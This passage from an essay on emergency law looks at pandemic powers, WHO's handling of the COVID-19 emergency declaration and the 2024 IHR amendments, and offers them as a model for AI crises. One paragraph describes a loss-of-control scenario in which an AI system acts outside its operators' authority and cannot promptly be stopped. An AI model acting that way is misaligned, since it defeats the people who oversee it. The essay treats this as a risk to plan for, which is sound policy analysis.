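# Pandemic emergency law as a model for AI crises: the International Health Regulations, COVID-19 powers and the inquiries that followed

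## Emergency powers granted in advance and how to judge them

Emergency powers are legal powers that a government may use only in a crisis and that exceed its ordinary ones. Public health statutes contain many of them. Once a dangerous disease appears, a minister or health official can close premises, restrict travel or order people into quarantine. Internationally, the International Health Regulations (IHR), a binding treaty, govern how states report and respond to health threats that cross borders. They also allow the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). COVID-19 brought nearly all of this law into use within a few months. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin's *Exceptionality* (2022) cites a tracker that lists 112 countries as having declared an emergency under their own law.

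Legislatures grant emergency powers in advance because an infection spreads while they debate. An order to stay at home takes away a liberty, so the official who gives it needs legal authority. *Chaos and Rules* (Gross, 2003) recounts John Locke's argument that legislatures cannot foresee every danger and often move too slowly to meet a new one, so the executive must be free to act for the public good without a law, and sometimes against one. Modern constitutional states have mostly tried instead to set out emergency powers in law before they are needed.

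### Three legal routes

Pre-authorization means that a legislature or treaty grants a power before an emergency and attaches conditions to it. A power's trigger is the condition that must hold before officials may use it. Australia relied heavily on this route. On 16 March 2020, Victoria's health minister declared a state of emergency under the state's Public Health and Wellbeing Act 2008. The declaration allowed authorized officials to use the powers set out in the Act. Two days later, the Governor-General declared a human biosecurity emergency for the whole country under the federal Biosecurity Act 2015, so neither declaration needed a new statute.

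A government that lacks a suitable power can ask the legislature to pass one quickly. Danish members of parliament had 12 hours to review amendments to the Epidemics Act, the legal scholar Joelle Grogan noted for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD). British members had four days to review the Coronavirus Act 2020.

Officials can also act first and seek ratification afterward. In 1861, at the start of the American Civil War, President Abraham Lincoln took military measures without waiting for Congress. He told Congress on 4 July that he had taken them "whether strictly legal or not" and trusted it to ratify them. On 6 August Congress ratified all his actions concerning the armed forces and the militia.

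Real systems often combine these routes. For example, Article 123 of the Indian Constitution gives the President a standing power to legislate by ordinance when he is satisfied that circumstances require immediate action, but an ordinance lapses six weeks after Parliament returns unless Parliament approves it.

The main argument for legislating in advance is that lawmakers can think about safeguards before anyone is frightened. The argument against it is that a law written for every emergency may be too broad. In 2016 a New Zealand parliamentary committee reviewed the laws that followed the Canterbury earthquakes and advised against a general emergency statute, because emergencies differ so much that the statute would have to be "unacceptably broad". The committee thought New Zealand had shown it could quickly write a law for a particular disaster, and it wanted any such law to include limits: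 a list of the Acts that ministers could override, a panel led by a retired judge to check each order beforehand, access to the courts, and renewal at least every three years.

*Some Notes on Emergency Legislation* (2020), on the blog Administrative Law Matters, lists the drawbacks of passing laws quickly. Drafters have less time to fix errors, outside groups have less chance to comment, and ministers may use the bill to pass measures that are not urgent. The British House of Lords Constitution Committee had recommended that any minister who wants a fast-track law should first explain why it is necessary, whether existing statutes would do, and whether the bill has a sunset clause.

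A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Its strength as a safeguard depends on what lawmakers can do when that date arrives. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005 allowed the government to restrict terrorism suspects through control orders, and the power lapsed each year unless Parliament voted to continue it. Parliament could not amend the power at renewal, so opposition members who disliked control orders could only vote to keep them, vote to scrap them or abstain. Administrative Law Matters reports that the annual vote was still useful because it prompted expert committees to examine how ministers had used the power.

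### Theories of emergency power

In *The Law of the Exception* (2004), John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino distinguished two ways a legal system can provide for emergency powers. In the constitutional model, which descends from the Roman Republic's temporary dictators, the constitution itself provides for a state of emergency and names who may declare it. In the legislative model, the legislature passes ordinary statutes that delegate special and temporary powers to the executive, then supervises their use. Ferejohn and Pasquino observed that established democracies seldom invoke their constitutional emergency provisions and prefer statutes. These provisions vary a good deal between countries. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* scores constitutions on six elements of their emergency provisions and sorts them into six clusters.

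Some constitutions would have been little help in 2020. Japan's has no provision for a state of emergency, and Ireland's covers only war or armed rebellion. The legislative model therefore describes most of what governments did about COVID-19. Its weakness is that a statute remains law after the danger has passed.

Gross built his theory on that weakness. He argued that governments in a crisis will do what they think necessary regardless of the constitution, and that when lawmakers or judges adapt the law to accommodate them, the changes outlive the crisis. His best example is the right to silence in the United Kingdom. In 1988 the government curtailed it in Northern Ireland, citing the fight against terrorism, but the order applied to every criminal suspect there. Six years later Parliament copied the provisions almost word for word into the criminal law of England and Wales.

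Gross's remedy, the Extra-Legal Measures model, leaves the rule intact and has the official break it openly. If police torture a suspect to make her reveal where a bomb is hidden, the torture remains illegal. The officials must disclose what they did, and the public then decides, through elections, the legislature, prosecutors or juries, whether to punish them or ratify the act. Because officials cannot know in advance what the public will decide, they have a reason to break the law only when the need is extreme. Gross found a precedent in the case of Captain Little, an American naval officer. The Supreme Court held in 1804 that Little had acted illegally while following presidential instructions. He had to pay damages, and Congress later reimbursed him.

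Gross himself raised several difficulties with the model. A government that breaks the law weakens the habit of obeying it. The deterrent also fades if ratification becomes routine, and he conceded that the United States now indemnifies its officials almost automatically when people sue them over constitutional violations. Disease poses a further difficulty, because Gross wrote about violent crises and expressly set natural disasters aside. His model suits a single act by a few identifiable people, whereas a lockdown consists of thousands of police decisions, fines and closures over many months, each of which needs a rule that the public can look up. It is hard to see how a country could do all that outside the law and ratify it afterwards.

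David Dyzenhaus objected to the model on principle. In *The Constitution of Law* (2006) he argued that law is a moral resource that can guide a state even under great stress, provided judges, the legislature and the executive all take part. *The compulsion of legality*, his direct reply to Gross in a volume that Victor Ramraj edited, begins with Carl Schmitt, the German theorist who held that emergencies expose the limits of law and that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception. In Dyzenhaus's view, Gross concedes too much to Schmitt by having officials act outside the law. He thinks the pressure on governments to justify their acts as lawful is worth keeping because it can push institutions to invent better controls, though he accepts that it can also produce a mere show of legality.

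The show of legality is a serious problem for Dyzenhaus's side, and he gave an example of it himself. After 2001, Britain detained foreign terrorism suspects without trial under a statute that had an expiry date and provided for periodic review by a special tribunal. Because the government assumed that the threat was permanent, Dyzenhaus concluded that the detainees were still in a "legal black hole". Gross could cite this case as proof that emergency law fails to restrain anyone, and Dyzenhaus would answer that the institutions should have done their work better. Their disagreement depends on whether better institutions are a realistic hope. That is partly an empirical question, and COVID-19 produced much evidence on it.

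### Derogation from human rights treaties

International law takes a middle position. It allows a state to derogate from a human rights treaty, which means formally suspending part of its obligations for the length of an emergency. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), the main United Nations treaty on civil liberties, sets the conditions. The state must officially proclaim a public emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". Its measures may go only as far as the situation strictly requires, must be consistent with its other international obligations, and may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion. The state must also notify the other parties through the UN Secretary-General. States may not derogate from some rights, including the ban on torture, so even a public that ratified the act in Gross's bomb case could not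 protect the officials from proceedings abroad.

The phrase "strictly required" in Article 4(1) of the ICCPR implies that measures must be necessary and proportionate. Unlike its counterpart in the American Convention on Human Rights, the article has no express time limit. But the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the ICCPR, reads the phrase as limiting a measure's duration as well as its scope. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, similarly says that domestic emergency powers should be necessary, proportionate, limited in time, and subject to effective control by parliament and the courts.

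Few states derogate in practice. Although 112 declared emergencies at home, Ní Aoláin lists only eight that had derogated from the European Convention on Human Rights, including Albania, Estonia, Latvia and Serbia. Some did not need to, since many rights already permit proportionate limits to protect public health. She also argues that states hold back because giving notice reveals to other governments that the state is in trouble and invites scrutiny, while a state that gives none faces almost no consequences. Derogation has worked well on a small scale, as when Georgia used it for an outbreak of bird flu in a single district and withdrew it promptly. The IHR do not fill the gap, because they lack standards of fair process for isolation and quarantine.

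### Five tests

Whether a measure is labelled an emergency power is a poor guide to its quality. Grogan's comparison for the WFD found abuse and good practice both in countries that declared an emergency and in countries that relied on ordinary health law. Measures of both kinds can be judged by the same five tests.

The test of speed is whether a power was available in time, even if the government then chose not to use it. Sweden, for example, quickly introduced new national powers during the pandemic but did not use them (Grogan, 2022, *COVID-19, The Rule of Law and Democracy*).

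The test of fit is whether the law covered what officials did with it. Old statutes often fail this test. Nepal's Infectious Diseases Act dates from 1964, and governments that stretched laws of that age to justify a national lockdown risked exceeding what the drafters intended. A law can also be too loose, as when Estonia's government put measures unrelated to the virus into its emergency package.

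The test of control is whether legislatures and courts had a say early enough to matter. In April 2020 Israel's Supreme Court held that the security service could track citizens' location data only if parliament passed a statute for it. Scholars dispute how common such checks were. Grogan, who drew on studies of 64 countries, found that executives dominated and parliaments lost influence in a worrying number of them. Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg surveyed over a hundred countries for *The Bound Executive* and found more restraint from legislatures, courts and regional governments than the usual theory of crisis government would predict. The two findings may be compatible, since a parliament can object now and then and still lose influence overall. *The Political Constitution of Emergency Powers* (2007) argues that political controls sometimes work faster than legal ones, so the first check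 need not come from a court.

One test of emergency powers is whether they ended. An expiry date in the statute is not enough to show this, because a legislature can renew a power by habit, and a government can move it into permanent law, as happened with restrictions on the right to silence. A commentary from Temple University says that US presidents routinely renew emergencies and that Congress and the courts do little to stop them.

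The criterion of learning is whether a review changed anything. South Korea had a large outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS in 2015, and by 2016 its disease control agency had a round-the-clock emergency operations centre with rapid response teams. Britain rehearsed an influenza pandemic in 2016, and its chief medical officer reportedly said afterwards that "a lot of things need improving". In *Legal Provision for Crisis Preparedness*, Patricia Lewis (2020) described British stocks of protective equipment as inadequate four years later. She proposed a legal duty on governments to report to parliament every year on their stockpiles, their drills and how they had acted on the findings.

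The tests can conflict. A vague statute will do well on speed and may pass on fit, since it covers almost anything, but it leaves a court very little to enforce. Narrow triggers make a statute easier to enforce but more likely to miss the next emergency.

Writers on AI look to pandemic law because they fear a similar crisis. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included leading researchers and company heads. One scenario behind such warnings is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' authority and they cannot promptly stop it. Such an event could cross borders quickly, and governments would depend on specialists to interpret it. A frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models) would probably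 hold the first evidence, much as a hospital or the state where an outbreak begins does in a pandemic. Proposals for emergency powers over AI already exist, but they have no record comparable to that of pandemic law, which governments all over the world used on their own populations for two years or more. The comparison is imperfect because an AI system, unlike a virus, has an operator to whom a government can give orders.

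## The WHO's alarm over COVID-19

Only the WHO's Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). The declaration is meant to warn governments early, so that they use their own legal powers promptly and in roughly the same way. It gives no official the power to close a school or detain a traveller. The states that wrote the PHEIC rules in 2005 had in mind severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), an earlier coronavirus disease that spread abroad from southern China in 2002 and 2003 and killed 774 people.

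### How the 2005 regulations work

When SARS appeared, the IHR dated from 1969 and by then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. States had no duty under them to report a new illness, and China did not tell WHO about the outbreak until February 2003, about three months after it began. WHO's staff improvised by collecting reports from any source they could find, criticizing governments in public, and advising people not to travel to affected places. According to Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal's *The World Health Organization's Emergency Powers* (2022), WHO had no explicit mandate to recommend restrictions on travel and trade. Its advice was not binding, but it still affected the economies and politics of the places concerned. Member states thought the effort had succeeded, and in 2005 they ratified the improvised powers by writing them into the IHR.

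The revised regulations took effect in June 2007, and WHO counts 196 states as bound by them. Earlier versions depended on a closed list of diseases, but WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* defines "disease" as any illness, whatever its origin, that could do significant harm to people.

The process starts in the country where the outbreak occurs. Annex 1 of the IHR obliges each state to be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours. Officials then work through the chart in Annex 2, which has four questions:

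- Is the public health impact of the event serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Three days can therefore lawfully pass between national authorities receiving an urgent report and WHO receiving a notice. States must notify WHO of even a single case of SARS, smallpox or two other diseases, without using the chart.

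In *Updating the International Health Regulations*, Patel and George criticized the chart as unclear. Officials must judge for themselves what counts as serious or unusual, and must do so when they know least about the disease. A more basic problem was that many states could not detect an outbreak quickly. Patel and George cite a survey in which two-thirds of states fell short of the Annex 1 standards, and a later review of 182 countries in which only half had adequate operational readiness. Much of this information comes from governments assessing themselves, so the true situation may be worse.

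Article 9 allows WHO to use reports from sources such as news stories or doctors, without waiting for a state to notify it. WHO must first ask the state concerned to verify the reports, and under Article 10 the state has 24 hours to reply and hand over any available public health information. If the state then refuses WHO's offer to help assess the risk, WHO may share what it knows with other states when the danger is great enough. When a state has supplied information itself, Article 11 generally bars WHO from passing it to other governments until certain conditions hold, for example that the Director-General has declared a PHEIC or that WHO has confirmed international spread. This rule gives a government some reason to be frank with WHO, but it leaves neighbouring countries less well informed.

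An event is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) if it is extraordinary, poses a public health risk to other states through the international spread of disease, and may require a coordinated international response. Because the last two criteria concern what could happen, the Director-General can declare a PHEIC before the disease is spreading widely abroad.

Before declaring a PHEIC, the Director-General consults the state where the event arose. If the two have not agreed within 48 hours, the question goes to the Emergency Committee, a group of outside experts the Director-General selects from a standing roster. The committee also advises on what states should do. Neither the committee nor the affected state can veto a declaration. Article 12 lists what the Director-General must consider: the state's own information, the Annex 2 chart, the committee's advice, the scientific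 evidence, and an assessment of the risks to health and to international traffic.

Temporary recommendations accompany the declaration and can range from advice that no special measures are necessary to screening travellers at departure, quarantining them or refusing them entry. Each set expires after three months unless the Director-General extends it, and none may continue beyond the second annual World Health Assembly after the declaration. The declaration itself has no expiry date, and in practice the time limits on recommendations have been weak. The PHEIC for polio began in May 2014, and the Director-General was still renewing recommendations under it in 2023.

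Article 43 lets states go further than WHO recommends if their measures rest on scientific principles and evidence, and if no reasonably available alternative would protect people as well while restricting them or international traffic less. A state that refuses entry to travellers, or delays them for more than 24 hours, must send WHO its public health reasons within 48 hours. WHO can then ask it to reconsider, and another state affected by the measure can request talks.

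WHO cannot order a government to do anything, because the treaty defines its recommendations as non-binding advice. Its staff cannot inspect a hospital, laboratory or market without the government's consent, since the treaty allows WHO only to offer help with on-site assessments. It also cannot punish a state that reports late or ignores the rules. States in a dispute can go to arbitration, but only if they agree to it. WHO can still use publicity to press governments to act, which worked on some of them during SARS but had much less effect in 2020.

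### From the first signals to the word "pandemic"

WHO learned of the outbreak in Wuhan, China, on 31 December 2019 from public sources. Its office in China found a notice about cases of viral pneumonia on the city health commission's website. The same day, its system for scanning online reports picked up an item about the cluster on ProMED, a mailing list where specialists share news of outbreaks. On 1 January WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information under the verification procedure. They provided it on 3 January, reporting 44 patients with pneumonia of unknown cause, although Article 10 gives a state only 24 hours to share the information it has.

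On 5 January WHO published its first notice about the outbreak and advised against restricting travel or trade with China. Chinese scientists released the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus by 12 January, and on 13 January Thailand reported the first confirmed case outside China. On 20 January the Chinese authorities confirmed that the virus was passing from person to person. WHO counted 282 confirmed cases that day, four outside China.

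The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, convened the Emergency Committee on 22 January. WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020) records "divergent views" on whether the outbreak was a PHEIC, though members agreed that the situation was urgent. Tedros asked them to meet again the next day. By then China had 557 confirmed cases, and according to WHO travellers had carried the virus to Japan, South Korea, Thailand and Singapore. Some members still thought it too early to declare a PHEIC, partly because there was no intermediate level of alert. Tedros did not declare one, saying that the outbreak was an emergency in China but not yet a global one. On the same day, 23 January, Chinese authorities stopped travel out of Wuhan.

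The committee met again on 30 January for about five hours, according to WHO's *Statement on the second meeting* (2020). Chinese officials reported 7,711 confirmed cases and 170 deaths, according to the extracts in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Emergencies* (2020). Confirmed cases in China had grown almost fourteenfold in a week, and officials were also investigating 12,167 suspected cases. Outside China there were 83 cases in 18 countries, and the virus had spread between people in three of them. This time the members agreed that the outbreak met the criteria for a PHEIC, and Tedros declared one the same day.

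The WHO Director-General adopted the committee's advice as temporary recommendations. *WHO declares the new coronavirus outbreak a public health emergency* (2020), the statement as reprinted by the Indian biotechnology association ABLE, includes the committee's advice against any travel or trade restriction based on the information then available. The committee wanted governments to see the declaration as an expression of support and appreciation for China, according to the extract published by Rīga Stradiņš University. That wording may have made the decision easier for China to accept, but it also made the warning sound milder to everyone else.

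Forty-one days later, on 11 March, Tedros said that COVID-19 could be characterized as a pandemic. By then countries had reported more than 118,000 cases in 114 countries and 4,291 deaths. He said that WHO was alarmed by the spread and severity of the disease and by the level of inaction. The IHR had no alert level called "pandemic", and the word had no legal effect under them. *To tier or not to tier* traces the authority for using it to WHO's 2017 guide on managing the risk of pandemic influenza, which describes four phases: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. The public understood the word at once, though, and many governments announced their most drastic measures over the next two weeks.

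### The week before the declaration

WHO's member states requested a review in May 2020. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, chaired by Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, published its report in May 2021. *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for a PHEIC by 22 January, so Tedros could have declared one at least a week before he did, on 30 January. This is better evidence of a delay than Patel and George's 2021 statement that it was "widely accepted" that the declaration came late and that the delay cost lives and money. They cite estimates of the pandemic's total economic cost, which cannot show how much one week contributed.

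The dates support the panel. By 22 January a new virus was spreading between people and had reached several other countries, and the definition requires only a risk of international spread. But the committee's members did not know how severe the disease was or how easily it spread, and 557 cases was a small number for a country of 1.4 billion people. Health Policy Watch's *Laws Governing Global Health Emergencies Need Reform, Experts Say* attributes the delay to this uncertainty. *Post-pandemic reform discussions in international health law* blames WHO's late response on both China's early reluctance to report and WHO's fear of causing panic.

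Uncertainty had not stopped earlier declarations, according to the fullest study of how Emergency Committees explain their reasoning. In *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Hemmat and colleagues (2025) examined 101 statements that WHO published after committee meetings between April 2009 and November 2023. The statements came from ten committees, and seven of the outbreaks they considered were declared PHEICs. One researcher coded the statements by hand without fixing the categories in advance, and the whole team then agreed on the main themes.

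Researchers found that WHO's emergency committees had applied the criteria for declaring a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) inconsistently. In April 2009 WHO declared a PHEIC over H1N1 influenza after the first committee meeting, although the members acknowledged large gaps in the information. In 2016 the Zika committee cited gaps in knowledge as a reason to declare one. The committee on MERS, which is also caused by a coronavirus, gave the lack of established human-to-human transmission as a reason not to. In January 2020 the COVID-19 committee had evidence of such transmission but at first advised against a declaration.

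The same happened with the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018. At its first three meetings the committee advised against a PHEIC, even after cases had crossed into Uganda. It changed its advice after a case reached Goma, a city of two million, and also argued that a declaration would draw the world's attention. Attention is not one of the treaty's criteria, but the COVID-19 committee used the same argument at its fourteenth meeting to keep the PHEIC in force. That committee first referred to all three criteria in its May 2023 statement, which recommended ending the emergency.

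These inconsistencies matter because the published statement is one of the few checks on the decision. A government that disagrees with the Director-General has no court to go to and can judge the decision only by the reasons given. The researchers saw some improvement in the statements. They averaged 1,020 words before COVID-19 and 2,992 words afterwards, with more clinical data and declarations of conflicts of interest. The mpox committee of 2022 was the first to discuss each criterion explicitly. Tedros declared a PHEIC over mpox against its advice, which no Director-General had done before.

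The study has limits. Statements are negotiated summaries, so they may leave out the arguments that persuaded the members, and longer statements are not always better reasoned. One person did the coding, and another reader might have grouped the passages differently. However, the inconsistencies are easy to check, and the researchers report that two earlier studies, one of 66 statements, reached similar conclusions.

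Several critics blame the yes-or-no design of the alarm. If the only options are a global emergency and no emergency, committee members who are worried but unsure will tend to wait. WHO officials shared this concern, and early in 2020 they told the organization's Executive Board that they would ask experts to develop an intermediate level of alert, Health Policy Watch reported. In May 2021 the IHR Review Committee, a second expert group that examined how the treaty had worked during the pandemic, proposed that WHO issue a formal notice about events that fall short of a PHEIC but still need an urgent response. When states amended the IHR in 2024, they added a higher level of alarm, the pandemic emergency, but no intermediate one.

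### The weeks after the declaration

On 30 January 2020, governments had the information they needed to act. WHO had sounded its highest alarm and published the case numbers, and the virus was spreading between people in several countries. But many governments did little until March. The Independent Panel called February a lost month and criticized the countries that chose to wait and see. It contrasted them with places such as South Korea and Vietnam, which moved early to contain the virus.

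The best defence of WHO is that if governments ignored its alarm for almost six weeks, an alarm one week earlier might have changed very little. This defence is strong but incomplete, because countries that did respond to the declaration would have gained a week, which is valuable when cases are multiplying more than tenfold in that time. The content of the alarm mattered too. On 30 January WHO told governments that the outbreak was an international emergency, that they should not restrict travel, and that China deserved their appreciation, and a health minister could reasonably conclude from this that the emergency was mostly in other countries.

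The two reviews drew different lessons. The Independent Panel thought the treaty was too conservative and held WHO back. It wanted WHO to be able to publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice. It also wanted the Director-General to declare a PHEIC on a precautionary basis. The Review Committee thought most of the text was sound and that the main failure was in how states had carried it out. It recommended that states regularly review one another's preparedness, on the model of the United Nations' human rights reviews.

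Evidence supports both positions. The declaration came late partly because Emergency Committee members hesitated over criteria that gave them little guidance, which supports the panel. But nothing in the IHR stopped governments from buying protective equipment or expanding testing in February, so the month they lost supports the Review Committee. Even so, compliance is hard to improve under a treaty without penalties, and the powers the panel wanted would need the consent of the same governments that had been slow to share information and act on it.

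The Review Committee also found that governments were confused about the difference between a PHEIC and a pandemic, according to *Pandemic* (2021), a legal essay. By 30 January WHO had already given the strongest warning available to it in law, but a minister who believed that a PHEIC was a preliminary stage would have been waiting for WHO to announce a pandemic.

### The effect of the alarm in national law

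One reason the declaration moved so few governments is that most national statutes do not mention it. *A legal mapping of 48 WHO member states* (2024), a review in *The Lancet*, looked for the terms "PHEIC" and "pandemic" in national emergency legislation. The researchers used government websites, two international databases of law and policy, a compendium of legal responses to COVID-19, and the joint external evaluations, in which outside experts assess a country's readiness for health emergencies. (The abstract gives the number of states as 28 in one place, but only 48 fits the percentages.)

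Only 16 per cent of the states referred to the PHEIC, WHO's formal term, anywhere in their legislation. The laws of 18 states (37.5 per cent) used WHO's informal term, "pandemic", although no binding treaty defined it at the time. The researchers concluded that this finding weakens the view of the IHR as a working alarm system.

Counting terms in statutes does not settle how much the alarm mattered. A health minister can act on a PHEIC under a general power that does not refer to it. Victoria's state of emergency and Australia's human biosecurity emergency, for instance, rested on triggers in Australian law. Where a statute does use one of the terms, it may permit officials to act, require them to act, or only list the term among its definitions. The 48 states are also only about a quarter of WHO's membership, so the percentages may not hold for the rest.

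Some laws did give the PHEIC legal effect. The American federal quarantine rules in force in 2020 counted a disease event as a public health emergency if the WHO Director-General had determined it to be a PHEIC. The director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention could also make that finding independently, so the rules did not require a WHO decision.

Using the PHEIC as one sufficient trigger among several avoids the main problem with tying domestic powers to an international alarm. A government whose statute allowed it to act only after a PHEIC would have had to wait until 30 January, even if it had wanted to screen travellers on the 22nd. An automatic link would also let an official in Geneva, whom no national electorate chose and whose decisions no national court can review, switch on coercive powers inside a country. With no link at all, the alarm's effect would depend on each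 government's willingness to heed it. Having several triggers lets a government act quickly without depending on WHO, while its legislature and courts control how it uses the power.

The WHO's description of COVID-19 as a pandemic on 11 March 2020 had no legal standing, but it had more influence that month than the formal declaration of an international emergency. *Pandemic* notes that several governments cited the description in their own emergency declarations. President Donald Trump's proclamation of a national emergency in the United States, two days later, was one of them. The declarations did not make governments act alike. *Public Health Emergencies and Constitutionalism Before COVID-19* observes that states declaring emergencies over the same disease at the same time still adopt different measures, partly because the disease does not affect them equally.

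### How far states departed from the travel advice

States departed from the recommendations most openly at their borders. The day after the committee advised against travel restrictions, the United States announced it would bar most foreign nationals who had been in mainland China during the previous 14 days. Australia did much the same on 1 February. By 27 February, 38 countries had reported to WHO measures that significantly interfered with international traffic, including refusals of entry, visa restrictions and quarantine. In April the UN World Tourism Organization found that every destination in the world had introduced some kind of travel restriction.

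These measures may have been lawful. Article 43 allows a state to seek more protection than WHO recommends, and in February 2020 nobody had good evidence about how much a border closure would slow this virus. At the end of that month, WHO conceded that such measures could be justified early in an outbreak because they might give a country a few days to prepare. It objected to using them for longer or in place of testing and contact tracing.

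The duty to give reasons is much clearer, but states neglected it, and the treaty set no penalty for doing so. *Post-pandemic reform discussions in international health law* reports that most countries imposed restrictions far beyond WHO's advice without giving reasons. WHO therefore could not compare the evidence behind the closures or ask for a particular one to be lifted, and countries facing closures had no stated justification to dispute.

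Countries that report outbreaks honestly can suffer for it. In November 2021 scientists in South Africa identified the Omicron variant, and the government promptly made the finding public. Within days dozens of countries had stopped flights from southern Africa, although WHO had advised against blanket travel bans and the variant was already present in Europe. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill in genetic sequencing. Any government that later found a dangerous variant would know this had happened, and the IHR gave it no assurance of better treatment.

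## The amended health regulations and the 2026 Ebola emergency

Member states began rewriting the IHR in 2022, while COVID-19 was still a PHEIC. They proposed more than 300 changes, some far-reaching. One would have removed "non-binding" from the definition of WHO's recommendations. Negotiators dropped that proposal, and on 1 June 2024 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, adopted a more modest set of amendments by consensus.

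### What the 2024 amendments changed

The most visible addition, the pandemic emergency, is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

- The disease has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds what the health systems of those states can cope with, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
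- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves the whole of government and society.

The Director-General declares a pandemic emergency by the same procedure as a PHEIC, and the recommendations are still only advice. The change finally gives the word "pandemic" a legal meaning, but it could worsen the confusion of 2020 by giving ministers a better excuse to wait when an outbreak is "only" a PHEIC and not yet at the higher stage.

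Each state must also name a National IHR Authority to coordinate how it carries out the treaty. Previously the IHR required only a focal point, an office that WHO could reach at any hour, and many of these offices had little influence over other ministries. A new committee of all the parties will review implementation, but it can only advise and assist. The Independent Panel had wanted WHO to have the right to send investigators without a government's consent, but the amendments did not grant it.

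Poorer countries, which had waited for vaccines in 2021 while richer ones bought up the supply, secured provisions on equity and finance. Once the Director-General declares a PHEIC, WHO must help states obtain the health products they need and work to remove barriers to obtaining them. A Coordinating Financial Mechanism is meant to identify money for developing countries and direct it to them, but it cannot collect contributions. States' duty to help one another depends on their available resources.

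### Consent by silence

Under WHO's constitution, an amendment to the health regulations binds every party that does not reject it in time, whereas most treaties bind only the states that ratify them. The Director-General notified states of the 2024 amendments on 19 September 2024, giving them ten months to object, and the amendments entered into force on 19 September 2025. States had shortened this timetable in 2022, at the urging of the United States and others. Four countries that had not accepted the shorter timetable, including New Zealand and the Netherlands, had an extra year.

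The rule helpfully gives almost every country the same text on the same day, but it lets a government commit its country by doing nothing, and parliament may never debate the matter. Critics also objected that negotiators settled the final wording on the day of adoption, although the IHR require WHO to circulate proposed amendments four months before the Assembly votes. Supporters replied that WHO had circulated the original proposals more than a year earlier. That reply fits the wording of the requirement better than its purpose, because nobody outside the negotiations could study the adopted text before the vote. Ten months was still long enough for a government to object, as Italy did.

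### The American departure

President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His order cited WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform, its lack of independence from member states' political influence, and American contributions that he considered unfairly high compared with China's. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. When Congress approved joining WHO in 1948, it required the United States to give a year's notice before leaving and to pay the dues owed for that year. The government gave the notice but left large sums unpaid.

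The United States rejected the amendments separately. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio jointly announced the decision on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. They argued that the amendments expanded WHO's role in emergencies, used vague terms, favoured political aims such as solidarity over effective action, and did nothing about China's influence over WHO. Kennedy warned that they opened the way to lockdowns and travel restrictions ordered from Geneva.

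Tedros replied that the amendments respected national sovereignty and that WHO could not mandate lockdowns. The text supports him on this, because it still defines recommendations as non-binding advice and affirms each state's right to make its own health laws. The complaint about China is harder to answer, because a government that hides an outbreak faces no greater penalty under the amendments than before. But fixing that would require a stronger WHO, which the administration also did not want.

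Whether the IHR still bind the United States is unsettled. An amendment does not take effect for a state that rejects it, so the US rejection alone left the 2005 text in force between the United States and the other parties. The effect of the US withdrawal from WHO is less clear. The stronger view seems to be that the United States is a party in its own right and remains bound. The IHR admit non-members and allow them to leave on six months' notice, which would make little sense if a state's obligations depended on WHO membership. Kennedy and Rubio's statement also fits this view, since they explained that the amendments would have become binding regardless of the withdrawal. On the other view, the IHR bound the country only because it was a WHO member, and the obligation ended with its membership. No tribunal has decided the question, which matters because a state bound by the 2005 text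 must justify its travel restrictions to WHO.

### The Pandemic Agreement

States negotiated a second treaty alongside the amendments. On 19 May 2025 a committee of the Assembly approved the WHO Pandemic Agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 countries abstaining, including Russia, Italy, Poland and Iran. The full Assembly adopted it the next day. The United States took no part.

Opponents had feared from the start of the negotiations that WHO would gain power over national governments. In response, the drafters included a clause stating that nothing in the agreement gives WHO authority to direct or change any country's laws or policies. The clause specifically mentions the measures opponents feared most: banning or admitting travellers, compulsory vaccination, and lockdowns.

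Under the agreement's main bargain, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous microbes, and participating manufacturers would in return set aside products for WHO to distribute. During a pandemic emergency, the target is 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they are produced, with at least half of that donated and the rest sold at affordable prices. This would give countries some reward for openness, though it would not protect them from flight bans like those South Africa faced over Omicron.

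Governments left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, which the Assembly was supposed to consider in May 2026. Developing countries wanted enforceable contracts with companies that use the data, while countries with large pharmaceutical industries worried that strict conditions would slow research. The negotiators missed the deadline, and in November they reaffirmed that they would finish in time for the Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). No country can sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and 60 must then ratify it, so it was not in force when the next emergency came.

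### The Ebola declaration of May 2026

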